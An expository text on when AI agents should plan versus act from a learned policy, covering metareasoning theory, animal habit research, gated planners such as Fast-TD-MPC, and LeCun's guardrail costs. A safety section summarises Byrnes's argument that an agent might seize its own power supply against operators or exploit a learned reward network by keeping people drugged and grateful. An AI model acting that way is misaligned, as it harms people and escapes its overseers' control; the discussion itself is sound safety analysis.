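An agent with both modes needs a rule, called a *gate*, for choosing between them at every step. The gate either accepts the policy's action or starts a search. It has to be much faster than the search, because otherwise skipping the search would save little time.

### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, treated a computation as a kind of action, with a cost in time and a benefit in better decisions. The *value of computation* is the difference between the two:

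value of computation = expected gain from a changed action − cost of the delay

The agent should plan if this number is positive. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz et al., 1989) defines a similar "expected value of computation".

Suppose a driver knows that the main road takes 10 minutes. A side road takes either 8 or 16 minutes, with equal probability, and a traffic map would show which. Without the map, the driver takes the main road, because the side road averages 12 minutes. Checking the map saves 2 minutes half the time, or 1 minute on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than a minute. If the side road takes either 11 or 13 minutes, checking saves no time even though the driver is uncertain about the side road, because the main road is faster either way.

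An agent can't calculate the exact gain from planning without doing the planning, because the gain depends on what the search would find. To calculate the expected gain, the agent needs probabilities for the possible results, which it has to estimate from something that takes less computation than the search, such as its record in similar states.

The value of one computation can also depend on the next. Suppose the side road crosses two bridges, each open with a probability of one half, and takes 4 minutes if both are open and 16 otherwise. Checking only one bridge is worth nothing, because even if it is open, the side road averages 10 minutes, the same as the main road. Checking both saves 1.5 minutes on average, because both are open a quarter of the time and the side road is then 6 minutes faster. A driver who evaluates each check separately would check neither bridge and miss this saving.

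Choosing the best computations can itself be a difficult planning problem. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that this choice is computationally hard in three basic settings. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, pointed out that time spent deciding how to reason is no longer available for solving the problem. Practical gates therefore replace the value of computation with a quick estimate, usually of how uncertain the policy is.

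### Two accounts of how animals choose

Neuroscientists study the same question in animals, which act partly from habit and partly by considering consequences. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain chooses between two controllers by comparing their uncertainty. One searches a tree of possible futures, and the other recalls a stored value for each action. Both estimate how likely an action is to lead to a reward, and both attach a variance to the estimate. In their model, the brain uses the estimate with the smaller variance for each action. If the search gives 0.8 with a variance of 0.02 and the stored value is 0.6 with a variance of 0.01, the brain uses 0.6. It then chooses an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen.

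The search's values have the lower variance early in training, because a single observation immediately affects all of them, whereas new information reaches stored values only gradually, passing from each state to the one before it. But a search through a large tree has to leave out some branches, and Daw and colleagues represent the resulting errors as noise that builds up with each step of the search. Stored values don't have this noise, so their variance can become the lower of the two after long training.

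Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that presses a lever and then enters a food tray. After enough training, habit controlled the lever press, two steps from the food, while search still controlled the tray entry, one step away. When the simulated rat had two actions that earned different foods, search kept control of both steps because the same amount of experience was spread over more possibilities. This pattern matches the results of experiments that test whether rats keep working for a food they no longer want.

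An artificial agent would save no time with this rule, because it has to run the search to find out how certain the results are. Daw and colleagues mention a version that weighs the benefit of each further search step against the resources it uses, but didn't simulate it.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, built a model around that trade-off. It estimates the benefit of searching from the habit system alone, which stores a probability distribution for the value of each action. Let a₁ be the action with the highest average value and a₂ the second best. The gain from learning that an action's true value is x is:

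- for a₁, the average value of a₂ minus x, if x is lower than that average
- for any other action, x minus the average value of a₁, if x is higher than that average
- 0 in all other cases, because the choice stays the same

The *value of perfect information* is the average of this gain over the action's distribution. A search that takes τ seconds forgoes an expected reward of R̄τ, where R̄ is the animal's recent average reward per second. The animal searches for an action's value only if the value of perfect information exceeds R̄τ.

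For example, suppose a₁ has an average value of 10, and the value of a₂ is normally distributed with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. Learning the true value of a₂ is then worth 0.17. If the average reward is 0.5 per second and a search takes 0.2 seconds, the animal gives up 0.1 in reward by searching, so it searches. If more training halves the standard deviation, the information is worth less than 0.01 and the animal acts from habit. Even a very uncertain value doesn't justify a search if it is far enough below the best one, because the search is very unlikely to change the choice.

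In a simulated lever task, the model stopped searching after about 100 trials. This agrees with an old observation that rats pause at a maze junction and look both ways less often after long training. The model also reproduced people's reaction times in an experiment where they learned when to respond to two symbols and the rule was later reversed. People were slow at first, became faster, and slowed again after the reversal. However, people's reaction times increase with the logarithm of the number of options, while the model's increase in direct proportion to that number.

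After the reversal, the model needed several trials to start searching again, because the habit system first had to collect enough bad results to become uncertain. This weakness matters for artificial gates too. The rule also assumes that search gives perfect information. If neither system has learned the task, the habit system is very uncertain, so the rule triggers a search that cannot help. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that the animal would then do better to act at random and learn. They expect such cases to be short-lived, because animals can often learn how a place works by looking at it.

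### A gate that learns when to plan

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a gate by reinforcement learning. Their agent has to reach a goal in as little time as possible, and time spent planning counts as much as time spent moving. An action from the policy takes one unit of time. A plan of k steps takes αk units to compute and k to carry out. With α = 0.5, a ten-step plan takes 15 units, so a policy that gets equally far in 14 steps is better despite its longer route.

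The reactive policy consists of four networks, which learned from a planner's actions in half of the test layouts. In tasks with continuous actions, the agent averages their four outputs. The uncertainty score is the variance among the outputs, added up over the action's dimensions. In tasks with discrete moves, the agent averages the four probability distributions to get a single distribution P̄, takes the most probable move, and calculates the entropy:

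u = −Σ P̄(a) log P̄(a)

Suppose there are two moves. If all four networks give the left move a probability of 95%, the score is 0.20. If two networks give 95% to the left move and the other two give 95% to the right, each move averages 50% and the score is 0.69. But the score is also 0.69 if all four networks have learned that both moves are equally good, in which case planning is of little use.

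The gate receives this score, the distance to the goal and its previous choice, along with the same information from its last three decisions. It doesn't receive the state, because a gate that had to interpret unfamiliar states would have the same problem as the policy. It can let the policy act once or call for a short, medium or long plan, which the agent carries out in full without replanning.

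Labiosa and Hanna compared the gate with agents that always made the same choice. The scores below are negative total times, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Task | Learned gate | Always react | Best fixed plan length | Share of the gate's choices that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 | 44% |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 | 24% |
| Fetch (robot arm) | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 | 77% |
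| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 | 51% |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | 20% |

The gate did best in every environment, though only narrowly in DoorKey and Navigation. The largest gains came in Fetch and in Box Push, a puzzle in which one wrong push can make the goal unreachable. The comparison did not include a simple gate, such as one that plans whenever the uncertainty score passes a threshold, or an agent that alternates between modes on a fixed schedule. The results therefore show that mixing the modes beats using only one, but not how much of the benefit comes from learning when to switch.

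Removing inputs from the gate gives some idea of which ones it relies on. Averaged over the five tasks, the score fell from −24.1 to −36.8 without the uncertainty score and to −43.5 without the history of earlier decisions. Most of the second drop comes from Box Push, which scored −110.7 without the history. Across the other four tasks, the average is about −24 for the full gate, −27 without the history and −28 without the uncertainty score. The history probably helps because it shows whether the agent is making progress, and a policy can be stuck without being uncertain. Removing an input sometimes raised the score. Box Push improved to −20.9 without the distance to the goal, and Navigation improved to −37.9 without the previous choice.

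The gate also planned less when planning took longer, but kept roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans. When Labiosa and Hanna added a little random noise to the agent's actions, reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, and long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. This was partly because the agent finished each plan without checking its state along the way, so an early error could spoil the rest of the plan. An agent that used MPC would replan after the error, and might have less reason to avoid planning when its actions are noisy.

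Another decision is how many steps an agent should carry out before it plans again. In *Metareasoning in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, O’Ceallaigh and Ruml studied this decision for agents that search and act at the same time. They also studied when an agent that can stay where it is should wait and plan further. They found that considering both decisions carefully can shorten the total time to the goal.

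In a further experiment on Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, the policy kept learning. The agent recorded every action that came from a plan, and the four networks trained on these recordings after each round. At first the gate triggered planning in layouts the policy hadn't learned, which produced training examples where they were most useful. As the networks came to agree, the agent planned less, and eventually it used the policy alone. This is the transition from planning to reacting that LeCun describes, with the gate selecting the training examples. The policy could eventually learn all the test layouts because they were a small, fixed set. An agent that keeps meeting new situations would have reason to keep planning.

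In all these experiments, the planner searched with the true rules of each task, so it was as reliable in unfamiliar layouts as in familiar ones. Labiosa and Hanna gave it this perfect model so they could study when to plan separately from how to learn a model, and they note that most real settings have no perfect model available.

### Fast-TD-MPC

Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, added a gate to an agent with a learned model. Their system, Fast-TD-MPC, starts from a fully trained TD-MPC2 agent and leaves its world model and planner unchanged. They prepare the rest in three steps:

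1. Run the planner, and record the encoded states and the actions it chooses.
2. Train a small network to output the planner's action in each state. The loss is the absolute difference between the two actions.
3. Let this distilled policy control the agent by itself, and record the states it visits. Calculate their mean z̄ and their covariance Σ, which describes how much each number in the encoded state varies and which numbers vary together.

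When the agent acts, the gate measures how far the current encoded state z is from those recorded states:

g(z) = (z − z̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z̄)

This is the square of the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures a deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. If two uncorrelated numbers in the state have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score for the first and 25 for the second. The policy acts if g is at or below a threshold τ; otherwise, MPPI plans.

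The average time per step is

t = t_encode + t_gate + ρ · t_planner + (1 − ρ) · t_policy + t_environment

where ρ is the share of steps on which the agent plans. On one type of processor, encoding took 0.35 milliseconds, the gate 0.17, the planner 26.3, the policy 0.38 and the simulator 1.4. With planning on 33% of steps, the total is 10.9 milliseconds. The planner accounts for 80% of that, so the speed depends almost entirely on how often the agent plans.

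Making each search smaller would have been less effective. When Goh and colleagues cut the number of candidate plans from 512 to 64, the time per step fell only from 27.3 to 26.9 milliseconds, because most of it was fixed overhead in the graphics processor. The average score on the DeepMind Control Suite fell from 820 to 639. The table gives the other results for the suite, averaged over 39 tasks. The percentiles refer to the scores of states that the distilled policy visits on its own, so a higher percentile means less planning.

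| Controller | Score | Time per step | Steps with planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2's planner | 820 | 27.3 ms | 100% |
| TD-MPC2's own policy | 560 | 1.9 ms | 0% |
| Distilled policy | 623 | 1.6 ms | 0% |
| Fixed schedule, half of all steps | 813 | 14.4 ms | 50% |
| Fixed schedule, one step in five | 743 | 6.6 ms | 20% |
| Gate, threshold at the median | 829 | 19.4 ms | 68% |
| Gate, 90th percentile | 785 | 6.5 ms | 18% |
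| Gate, 99th percentile | 650 | 1.9 ms | 1% |

With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the gated agent recovered 82% of the difference between the distilled policy and the planner, in less than a quarter of the planner's time. Planning on a fixed schedule for the same total time recovered 61%. So choosing when to plan helped, but planning at regular intervals gave two-thirds to three-quarters of the gated agent's improvement.

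The gate had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule on the other three collections. Meta-World has tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door. MyoSuite simulates a human hand with muscles, and ManiSkill2 has four tasks of lifting and stacking objects. Each cell gives the success rate and the time per step.

| Collection | Planner | Distilled policy | Gate, 90th percentile | Planning on one step in ten |
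|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (50 tasks) | 84%, 26.9 ms | 87%, 2.5 ms | 85%, 12.2 ms | 86%, 4.9 ms |
| MyoSuite (10 tasks) | 40%, 35.5 ms | 35%, 3.6 ms | 37%, 22.6 ms | 40%, 6.6 ms |
| ManiSkill2 (4 tasks) | 65%, 45.9 ms | 19%, 10.7 ms | 32%, 16.0 ms | 28%, 14.5 ms |

In Meta-World, the distilled policy was already as good as the planner, so the searches triggered by the gate took time without improving performance. On ManiSkill2, the gated agent's success rate was half the planner's. Planning on half of all steps did better, at 60%, but the task collection is too small to rank the methods. Goh and colleagues conclude that choosing when to plan matters most when only a few states need planning, and that a fixed schedule is otherwise a simpler alternative.

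They then disturbed the agents in five ways at once, with sensor noise, action noise, sudden pushes, altered gravity and an intermittent extra force. On the Control Suite, the planner's score fell to 616 and the distilled policy's to 405. The gated agent scored 586. With its threshold unchanged, it planned on 45% of steps instead of 18%, and took 13.6 milliseconds per step. An agent that planned on half of all steps did about as well, scoring 577 at 14.5 milliseconds per step, but it takes that long in calm conditions too. This is the best argument for a gate over a schedule, because designers usually don't know in advance how rough the conditions will be.

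### Unfamiliar states and the value of planning

Both of these gates measure unfamiliarity, either through disagreement among networks or through distance from known states. The value of computation depends instead on how much better the planner's action would be, and in some states unfamiliarity is a poor guide to that.

A policy can be confidently wrong even in a state it has visited a thousand times. In the worked example, the best action from s = 10 is −6, so a policy that outputs −5 there does 2.5 units worse than it could at every visit. If the delay from a search carries a penalty of 1 unit, the agent should plan each time. But no measure of distance from past states would trigger planning, because s = 10 is familiar. Disagreement among networks wouldn't trigger it either if they all learned −5 from the same examples.

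Goh and colleagues' gate is vulnerable to this problem because it learns what is familiar from the distilled policy's own behaviour, including its failures. On a task where a two-legged walker must run, the planner scored 886 and the policy 515. The gated agent scored 646 with its threshold at the 90th percentile and 884 at the median. The higher threshold evidently let the policy act in many states where planning would have helped.

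When the task was to make a humanoid run, the distilled policy scored only 13, compared with 453 for the planner. The gated agent scored 451, but it took 33.9 milliseconds per step, as long as planning every time. The policy presumably fell over at once, so most of the recorded states were of a humanoid on the ground, and the gate called the planner at every step because running was unfamiliar. Planning was the right choice here, but the gate was responding to unfamiliar states rather than to the policy's poor performance. If the humanoid did fall, the same gate could classify its position as familiar and give control to a policy that had never managed to get up.

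A second version of the gate is meant to correct this. It counts a state as familiar only if the policy earned at least as much reward there as the planner earns on average at the same point in an episode. On MyoSuite, this version reached 39% in 15.7 milliseconds, compared with 37% in 22.6 milliseconds for the first version. On the Control Suite, it ran at the same speed as the first version but scored 744 instead of 785. Using rewards to define familiarity therefore doesn't improve results on every benchmark.

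The opposite error is to plan in an unfamiliar state where planning doesn't help. Under the disturbances, the gated agent in Meta-World planned on 82% of steps, up from 39%, and succeeded 49% of the time. The distilled policy alone took about a ninth as long per step and succeeded 47% of the time, while the planner succeeded only 51% of the time. The gate correctly identified the states as unusual, but planning in them worked hardly any better than using the policy.

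One possible reason is that the states were also new to the world model, which makes model exploitation more likely. Planning is most useful in states covered by the model's training but not the policy's. Fast-TD-MPC has some such states, because TD-MPC2's world model was trained on a long and varied history, while the distilled policy was trained only on the finished planner's behaviour. If the model and the policy are trained on the same recordings, there may be far fewer. Even then, planning would keep some advantage if learned models generalise more robustly than policies. Labiosa and Hanna cite earlier evidence that they do, but their own experiments can't test this because their model was perfect.

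A better gate would estimate both the policy's error and the model's. Daw and colleagues' rule correctly compares the uncertainty of both controllers, but it can only be applied after the search has run. An ensemble of world models could estimate the model's uncertainty with less computation. If the policy is uncertain and the models' predictions agree about the result of its action, planning is promising. If both the policy and the models are uncertain, a cautious fallback such as slowing down may be better than either mode. The online check with a safe stored plan can catch a bad habit even in a familiar state, but only if the model is accurate.

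### The cost of switching late

A gate that examines only the current state can't start planning until the agent has reached a bad one. The unstable system from the discussion of compounding errors, s' = 1.5s + a, shows how harmful this delay can be. Suppose the policy always outputs 0.01, the planner can choose actions between −0.3 and +0.3, and the gate starts planning when s is above 0.5.

| Step | State under the policy | Gate | State one step later if the planner takes over |
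|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.32 | React | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.49 | React | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.75 | Plan | 0.82 |

At step 8, the planner could still have brought the state back towards 0, but the gate doesn't call the planner until step 9, when even the strongest correction is too weak to stop the state from growing. The limit is s = 0.6, where an action of −0.3 cancels the growth. But the threshold has to be below 0.39, because a state just under the threshold grows by half before the gate checks it again. A lower threshold means more planning in states that would have turned out to be harmless.

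Goh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their gate and suggest using the world model to look ahead. The agent could, for instance, run the policy inside the model for a few steps and apply the distance test to the predicted states. This would take a handful of predictions, compared with more than 9,000 for one of TD-MPC2's searches. In the example, if the gate looked one step ahead, the agent would start planning at step 8, in time to recover. The gate would again depend on the model being right about states that the agent rarely visits.

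The search adds to the delay when the agent is already in trouble. A car in a tight space can stop while its planner works, but a robot that has lost its balance keeps falling. Goh and colleagues report scores and computing times separately, on simulated tasks with a fixed number of steps, so their scores don't include the harm from an action that arrives too late. An average computing time of 6.5 milliseconds can also be misleading, because the agent still takes about as long as the original planner on the steps that need planning. A robot that needs a new command every 10 milliseconds would miss its deadline on each of those steps, unless the policy kept control until the plan was ready.

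Switching can also leave the planner without a useful starting point, because its previous plan is out of date after several reactive steps. Fast-TD-MPC therefore discards that plan and starts afresh, drawing 24 of its 512 candidates from TD-MPC2's own policy. Goh and colleagues compared this with reusing what remained of the old plan and found no significant difference in score or in how often the agent planned, with or without disturbances. But the plans were only three steps long, so nothing useful remained after two reactive steps, and the two methods were usually identical. Switching could do more harm to a planner with a long horizon, which depends more on its previous solution.

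## Changed goals and the costs a policy no longer consults

A policy can also fail in a familiar state if the agent's goal has changed. In the worked example, where s' = s + a, the target was 0. Suppose the designer moves it to 5, so that each step costs (s' − 5)² + a². A planner that looks two steps ahead uses the new cost immediately. At s = 10, the target is now 5 away instead of 10, so the planner's first action changes from −6 to −3. The stored policy, A(s) = −0.6s, still outputs −6 because its only input is the state, which hasn't changed.

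| | First action | New state | Second action | New state | Cost of both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, replanning each step | −3 | 7 | −1.2 | 5.8 | 15.08 |
| Stored policy | −6 | 4 | −2.4 | 1.6 | 54.32 |

The difference in total cost keeps growing because the planner approaches 5, where a step costs nothing, while the policy approaches 0, where each step costs 25.

### Giving the policy its goal as an input

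An obvious fix is to train one policy for many targets and give it the current target g as a second input. The policy A(s, g) = −0.6(s − g) then outputs −3 when s is 10 and g is 5, just as the planner does. GC-IDM, the policy that Nguyen and colleagues trained for LeWorldModel, receives its goal this way, as an encoded picture.

The formula works for any target, but a neural network is reliable only for goals similar to those it was trained on. GC-IDM, for example, usually failed to reach distant goals when trained only on goals one step away.

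The cost function can also change while the target stays the same. If a low battery quadruples the penalty on effort, the best first action from 10 towards 0 shrinks from −6 to about −3.1. The policy with a goal input still outputs −6, because g is still 0. The designer could add the effort penalty as a third input, but would have to anticipate that it might change. A planner can use any new cost function that it can calculate from the predicted states and actions.

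### Planners with an outdated value function

A planner that relies on a value function can also keep part of an old goal. Suppose it plans one step ahead and scores the end of the plan with V(s) = 0.618s², the exact value function for the old target. When the target moves to 5, the one-step cost is updated but V stays the same. At s = 10 the planner chooses an action of about −4.3, which lies between the best actions for the old and new targets. The state eventually settles at 3.1, between the two targets. A longer plan would reduce the influence of V, and retraining V would remove the error.

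The world model can also limit the planner, which can't calculate a new cost that depends on information the model leaves out. MuZero's model may leave out such information. Models that predict general features of an image are more likely to contain it.

When the dynamics change instead of the cost, planning has an advantage only after the agent corrects its model. If every action suddenly moves the agent twice as far, a planner with the old model still chooses −6 at s = 10, as the policy does. With the corrected model, the planner chooses about −4.1, while the policy keeps choosing −6 until it is trained on new examples.

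The disturbance tests by Goh and colleagues fit this account. On the Control Suite, the planner lost almost as many points as the distilled policy (204 against 218) because its world model was learned in calmer conditions and so was also out of date. The tests didn't change the rewards, so they can't show how the two modes would compare after a change of goal.

Marino and colleagues provide some evidence on changed objectives. Their network could optimise a new value estimate without retraining. It receives the gradient of the objective as an input, which an ordinary policy does not.

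### How psychologists test for habits

Psychologists use a similar change of goal to find out whether an animal acts from habit. Adams and Dickinson developed the standard procedure, called *outcome devaluation*, which de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe as follows:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea.
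3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers any food.

Withholding the food matters because a rat that received an unwanted pellet after each press could learn to stop pressing. Without food, the rat can adjust only by combining two things it already knows, that the lever produces pellets and that it no longer wants them.

After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food than for food they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing for it. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. The usual explanation is that repetition gradually strengthens a direct link from the situation to the response. In Daw and colleagues' model, the change happens because the stored values become more certain.

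This effect of training has been hard to reproduce in people. De Wit and colleagues made five attempts between 2011 and 2016. In the first, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist. One group had 2 training trials with each warning signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that wrist was safe. Responses to its signal fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist. Longer training did not significantly change this pattern, although the evidence for no effect was weak.

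The second experiment used loud noises instead of shocks and gave three groups of 24 people 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal. Responses fell by 79% on the side where the experimenters had removed the earpiece, and didn't fall on the other side. The group with the most training was, if anything, more sensitive to the change than the group with 48 trials.

In the third experiment, 43 people earned pictures of coins by pressing keys. They practiced some signals 32 times and others 160 times. A fictional stock market crash then made some coins worthless, and participants had to respond quickly while avoiding those coins. Again, longer training didn't produce stronger habits. The last two experiments failed to reproduce the only published success, in which Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for snacks over one day or three.

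These failures don't prove that people lack habits. Even 160 repetitions are few compared with years of locking the same front door, and participants who have just heard that a wrist is safe have good reason to think before responding. De Wit and colleagues conclude only that these tests may be insensitive to the length of training in people. Patients with compulsive disorders who do badly on such tests may therefore have weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

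Later experiments had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a game on participants' phones and found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. However, the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had more training and rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responses after a single session of about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in the first version of that experiment and about 30% in the second, and they haven't yet compared their measure with other tests of habit.

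The comparison between animals and artificial policies has a limit. Experimenters have to discover whether an animal is insensitive to a changed goal, and this seems to depend on its training and attention. A policy that receives only the state is insensitive however much it has been trained, because the goal is not one of its inputs.

### LeCun's argument for guardrails

This insensitivity matters for safety because LeCun expects an agent's costs to keep it safe. He prefers specifying an objective to programming a behaviour, because a fixed behaviour can be wrong in unexpected conditions, while an agent with an objective can look for another way to satisfy it. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of a lecture at Brown University, adds "guardrail" costs. The task cost scores the final predicted state, and the guardrail costs score the states along the way, so the search should reject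 a plan that reaches its goal by causing harm. In *Yann LeCun*, a TIME interview from his years at Meta, he said that a system with such hard-wired objectives "by construction" cannot produce an output that violates its guardrails.

The argument needs four premises:

1. Designers can write a guardrail cost that is high for every outcome they want to prevent.
2. Nothing the agent learns can weaken this cost, and no gain on the task can outweigh it.
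3. The world model correctly predicts which actions lead to those outcomes.
4. The agent carries out only actions that it has scored with the guardrail.

LeCun's 2022 design partly protects the guardrail from learning. The intrinsic cost is "immutable", which he considers necessary to prevent an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. But the total cost is a weighted sum of many terms, and the configurator can set the weights, so even a fixed guardrail has little effect if its weight is small.

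Even with a constant weight, a guardrail that is just one term in a sum can be outweighed by the other terms. Suppose the target is 0 again, but the agent must not end a step between 3.5 and 4.5, where there is a hole in the floor. Without the hole, the best plan from 10 stops at 4 and has a cost of 60. Stopping at the edge of the forbidden zone instead raises the cost to about 60.6. The planner stops at the edge if the penalty for entering the zone is 100, but it still goes to 4 if the penalty is 0.5, because avoiding the zone would add about 0.6. A planner that treats the guardrail as a strict constraint would discard every plan that enters the zone, however low its cost.

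In reactive mode, the agent does not score every action before taking it. If the designer adds the guardrail after the policy is trained, the policy still outputs −6 at s = 10, and the agent lands in the middle of the zone. The cost module may record the high cost, but only after the agent has moved. In this mode, a guardrail limits the agent only to the extent that training has built it into the policy.

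LeCun's 2026 slides mostly avoid this problem because they favour planning. He contrasts reactive "System 1" agents with planning "System 2" agents, and places the agents of his company, AMI Labs, in the second group. He also recommends model predictive control over reinforcement learning. An agent that plans every action satisfies the premise, but it gives up the speed that makes a policy attractive.

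### Keeping a guardrail in reactive mode

One remedy is to train the policy on plans that respect the guardrail, but a planner with a strict limit often goes right up to it, where even a small copying error can break the rule. In the example, −5.5 and −6.5 are equally good first actions, one for each edge of the zone. A policy trained by squared error on both learns their average, −6, and moves into the hole. Training on the cost made violations rarer in Ghezzi and colleagues' tests, but didn't eliminate them. A safety margin in the planner, like the one Alsmeier and colleagues calculated, can absorb small errors. If the designer adds a guardrail later, the policy has to be retrained before any of these methods can help.

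The agent can also check each action the policy proposes before executing it, by predicting the next state and evaluating the guardrail there. This takes one prediction instead of the thousands in a full search. The agent is then no longer strictly in reactive mode, because it uses the model and part of the cost. Checking only one step ahead can reveal a danger too late. A car speeding towards a wall may be clear of it in the next predicted state but already unable to stop. Hose and colleagues avoid this by checking a whole plan and keeping a safe one in reserve.

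Checking an action against a guardrail doesn't update the goal. If the target has moved to 5 and there is no hole, the action −6 passes the check, and the agent keeps pursuing the old target.

When its goal changes, the agent has to return to planning until it has a new policy. The gates described earlier wouldn't trigger this, because they respond to unfamiliar states and s = 10 is familiar. It would be better to trigger planning by the change itself. The configurator sets the agent's costs, so it could record the costs each policy was trained on and block any policy whose costs don't match the current ones. The agent wouldn't need new experience to retrain. As in MuZero's reanalysis, it could search again from the states in its memory, using the new cost, and train the policy on the results. This works well when someone announces the change, but not when a user's wishes change and nobody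 tells the agent.

### Whether anyone can write the right cost

Planning at every step still depends on a good cost function. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that LeCun's paper leaves the hardest part of designing one unsolved. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost might include drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, and social drives such as pleasure at the joy of nearby humans. Byrnes objects to each group separately.

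Hunger, pain and curiosity could all bring the agent into conflict with its operators. An agent that wants a full battery, and predicts that people might decline to recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Leaving out these drives wouldn't be enough to prevent this, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference.

The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but Byrnes doubts that anyone knows how to write them down. In one version he considers, people rate video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, a network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers freeze the network and use it as the cost. An agent could get excellent scores by keeping people permanently drugged and grateful. It might also find images that the network rates highly but that contain no happy people.

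This is model exploitation applied to the cost. The search settles on plans that the network, or the critic trained on its output, scores wrongly. Making the cost immutable protects it from drift but also preserves its mistakes. The problem is worse with a powerful agent, because it can bring about situations far outside the data people rated.

LeCun accepts that designing guardrails is a problem, but told TIME that it is less difficult than people claim and resembles writing laws for people. He compares AI safety to the decades of engineering that made airliners reliable. The analogy with laws supports him only in part, because laws work among people who mostly share some reluctance to harm one another, and courts can interpret a badly worded law. A planner has only the cost as written. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes by proposing changes to LeCun's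 architecture that might address these problems. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because human brains somehow produce kindness, but considers finding it an open technical problem.

### Direct and amortised optimisers

If a search can exploit a flawed cost, a policy may be safer. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) gives reasons to think so. A *direct* optimiser, such as a planner, works out its response to each new situation, while an *amortised* optimiser, such as a policy, applies a mapping it has already learned. Millidge argues that much of the classical worry about AI concerns direct optimisers of unlimited power, whereas most machine learning produces amortised ones.

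With enough computation, a direct optimiser can behave in ways completely unlike its past behaviour. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power to play extremely well, whereas an amortised player has to be trained on millions of games. Its play in new positions then depends on how well its network generalises. Millidge therefore expects fewer sudden jumps in ability from amortised systems.

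Extra computation lets a direct optimiser search further for unexpected solutions, but it only helps an amortised one match its training data more closely. If dangerous behaviour is very rare in that data, a closer match should make the system safer. The main remaining risk is misgeneralisation, where the network wrongly extends its training to a new situation. Designers can influence an amortised system through its data as well as its reward, and Millidge thinks this might let them give it a rough notion of human values.

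One objection in the comments on the post is that an agent with more computing power will usually generate more data, not just fit a fixed dataset better. If its exploration finds the same unwanted solutions a search would, the policy learns them, and removing them from the data may be as hard as restricting the search. This objection applies directly to policies trained on search, because their data consists of a direct optimiser's answers, including any that exploit the cost function.

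Another commenter questions whether designers can predict how an amortised system will behave in unfamiliar situations. Researchers have measured how a network's error falls with scale on data like its training data, but these measurements don't establish how it will behave on other kinds of data. Others doubt that the two categories will stay separate. Engineers can build a search around a network that proposes actions, and a network might learn to search internally, which Millidge also discusses. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a mainly amortised hybrid, and suggests that a language model reasoning step by step already does a basic form of planning. On that view, LeCun oversimplifies when he classifies agents based on language models as pure System 1.

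LeCun and Millidge reach nearly opposite conclusions because they worry about different failures. LeCun's planner is safer if the cost is right and circumstances change, because it applies the cost to each new situation. Millidge's amortised system is safer if the cost has a flaw that only an extensive search would find. A policy distilled from a planner can have both weaknesses. Suppose the designers wanted the target at 5 but set it to 0 by mistake. Once they correct the cost, the planner moves towards 5 at the next step, while the policy trained on its earlier searches keeps heading for 0.

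## How much planning a single forward pass can hold

Training could produce a policy network that compares possible futures within a *forward pass*, a single run from input to output, although Millidge treats a trained policy as a mapping that doesn't search. An agent with such a network would act in reactive mode by the definition used so far, because it consults no separate world model or cost, but it would still be planning in some sense.

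Three claims about such networks are easy to confuse:

- The network *represents* future moves, so researchers can read them from its internal activity.
- It *uses* these representations, so changing them changes its choice.
- It runs a *general search*, which would also find good actions for a new kind of goal.

Strong play alone doesn't establish any of them.

### A chess network trained on Stockfish's scores

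In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search a network can learn to reproduce. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another.

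They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's estimated chance of winning after a given move. The largest had 270 million parameters. To play, the agent runs the network once for each legal move, typically about 30 times, and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never generates the positions that would follow. Memorisation can't explain its results on chess puzzles, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

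The table gives Elo ratings from a tournament among the programs.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | – | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | – | – | 2711 |

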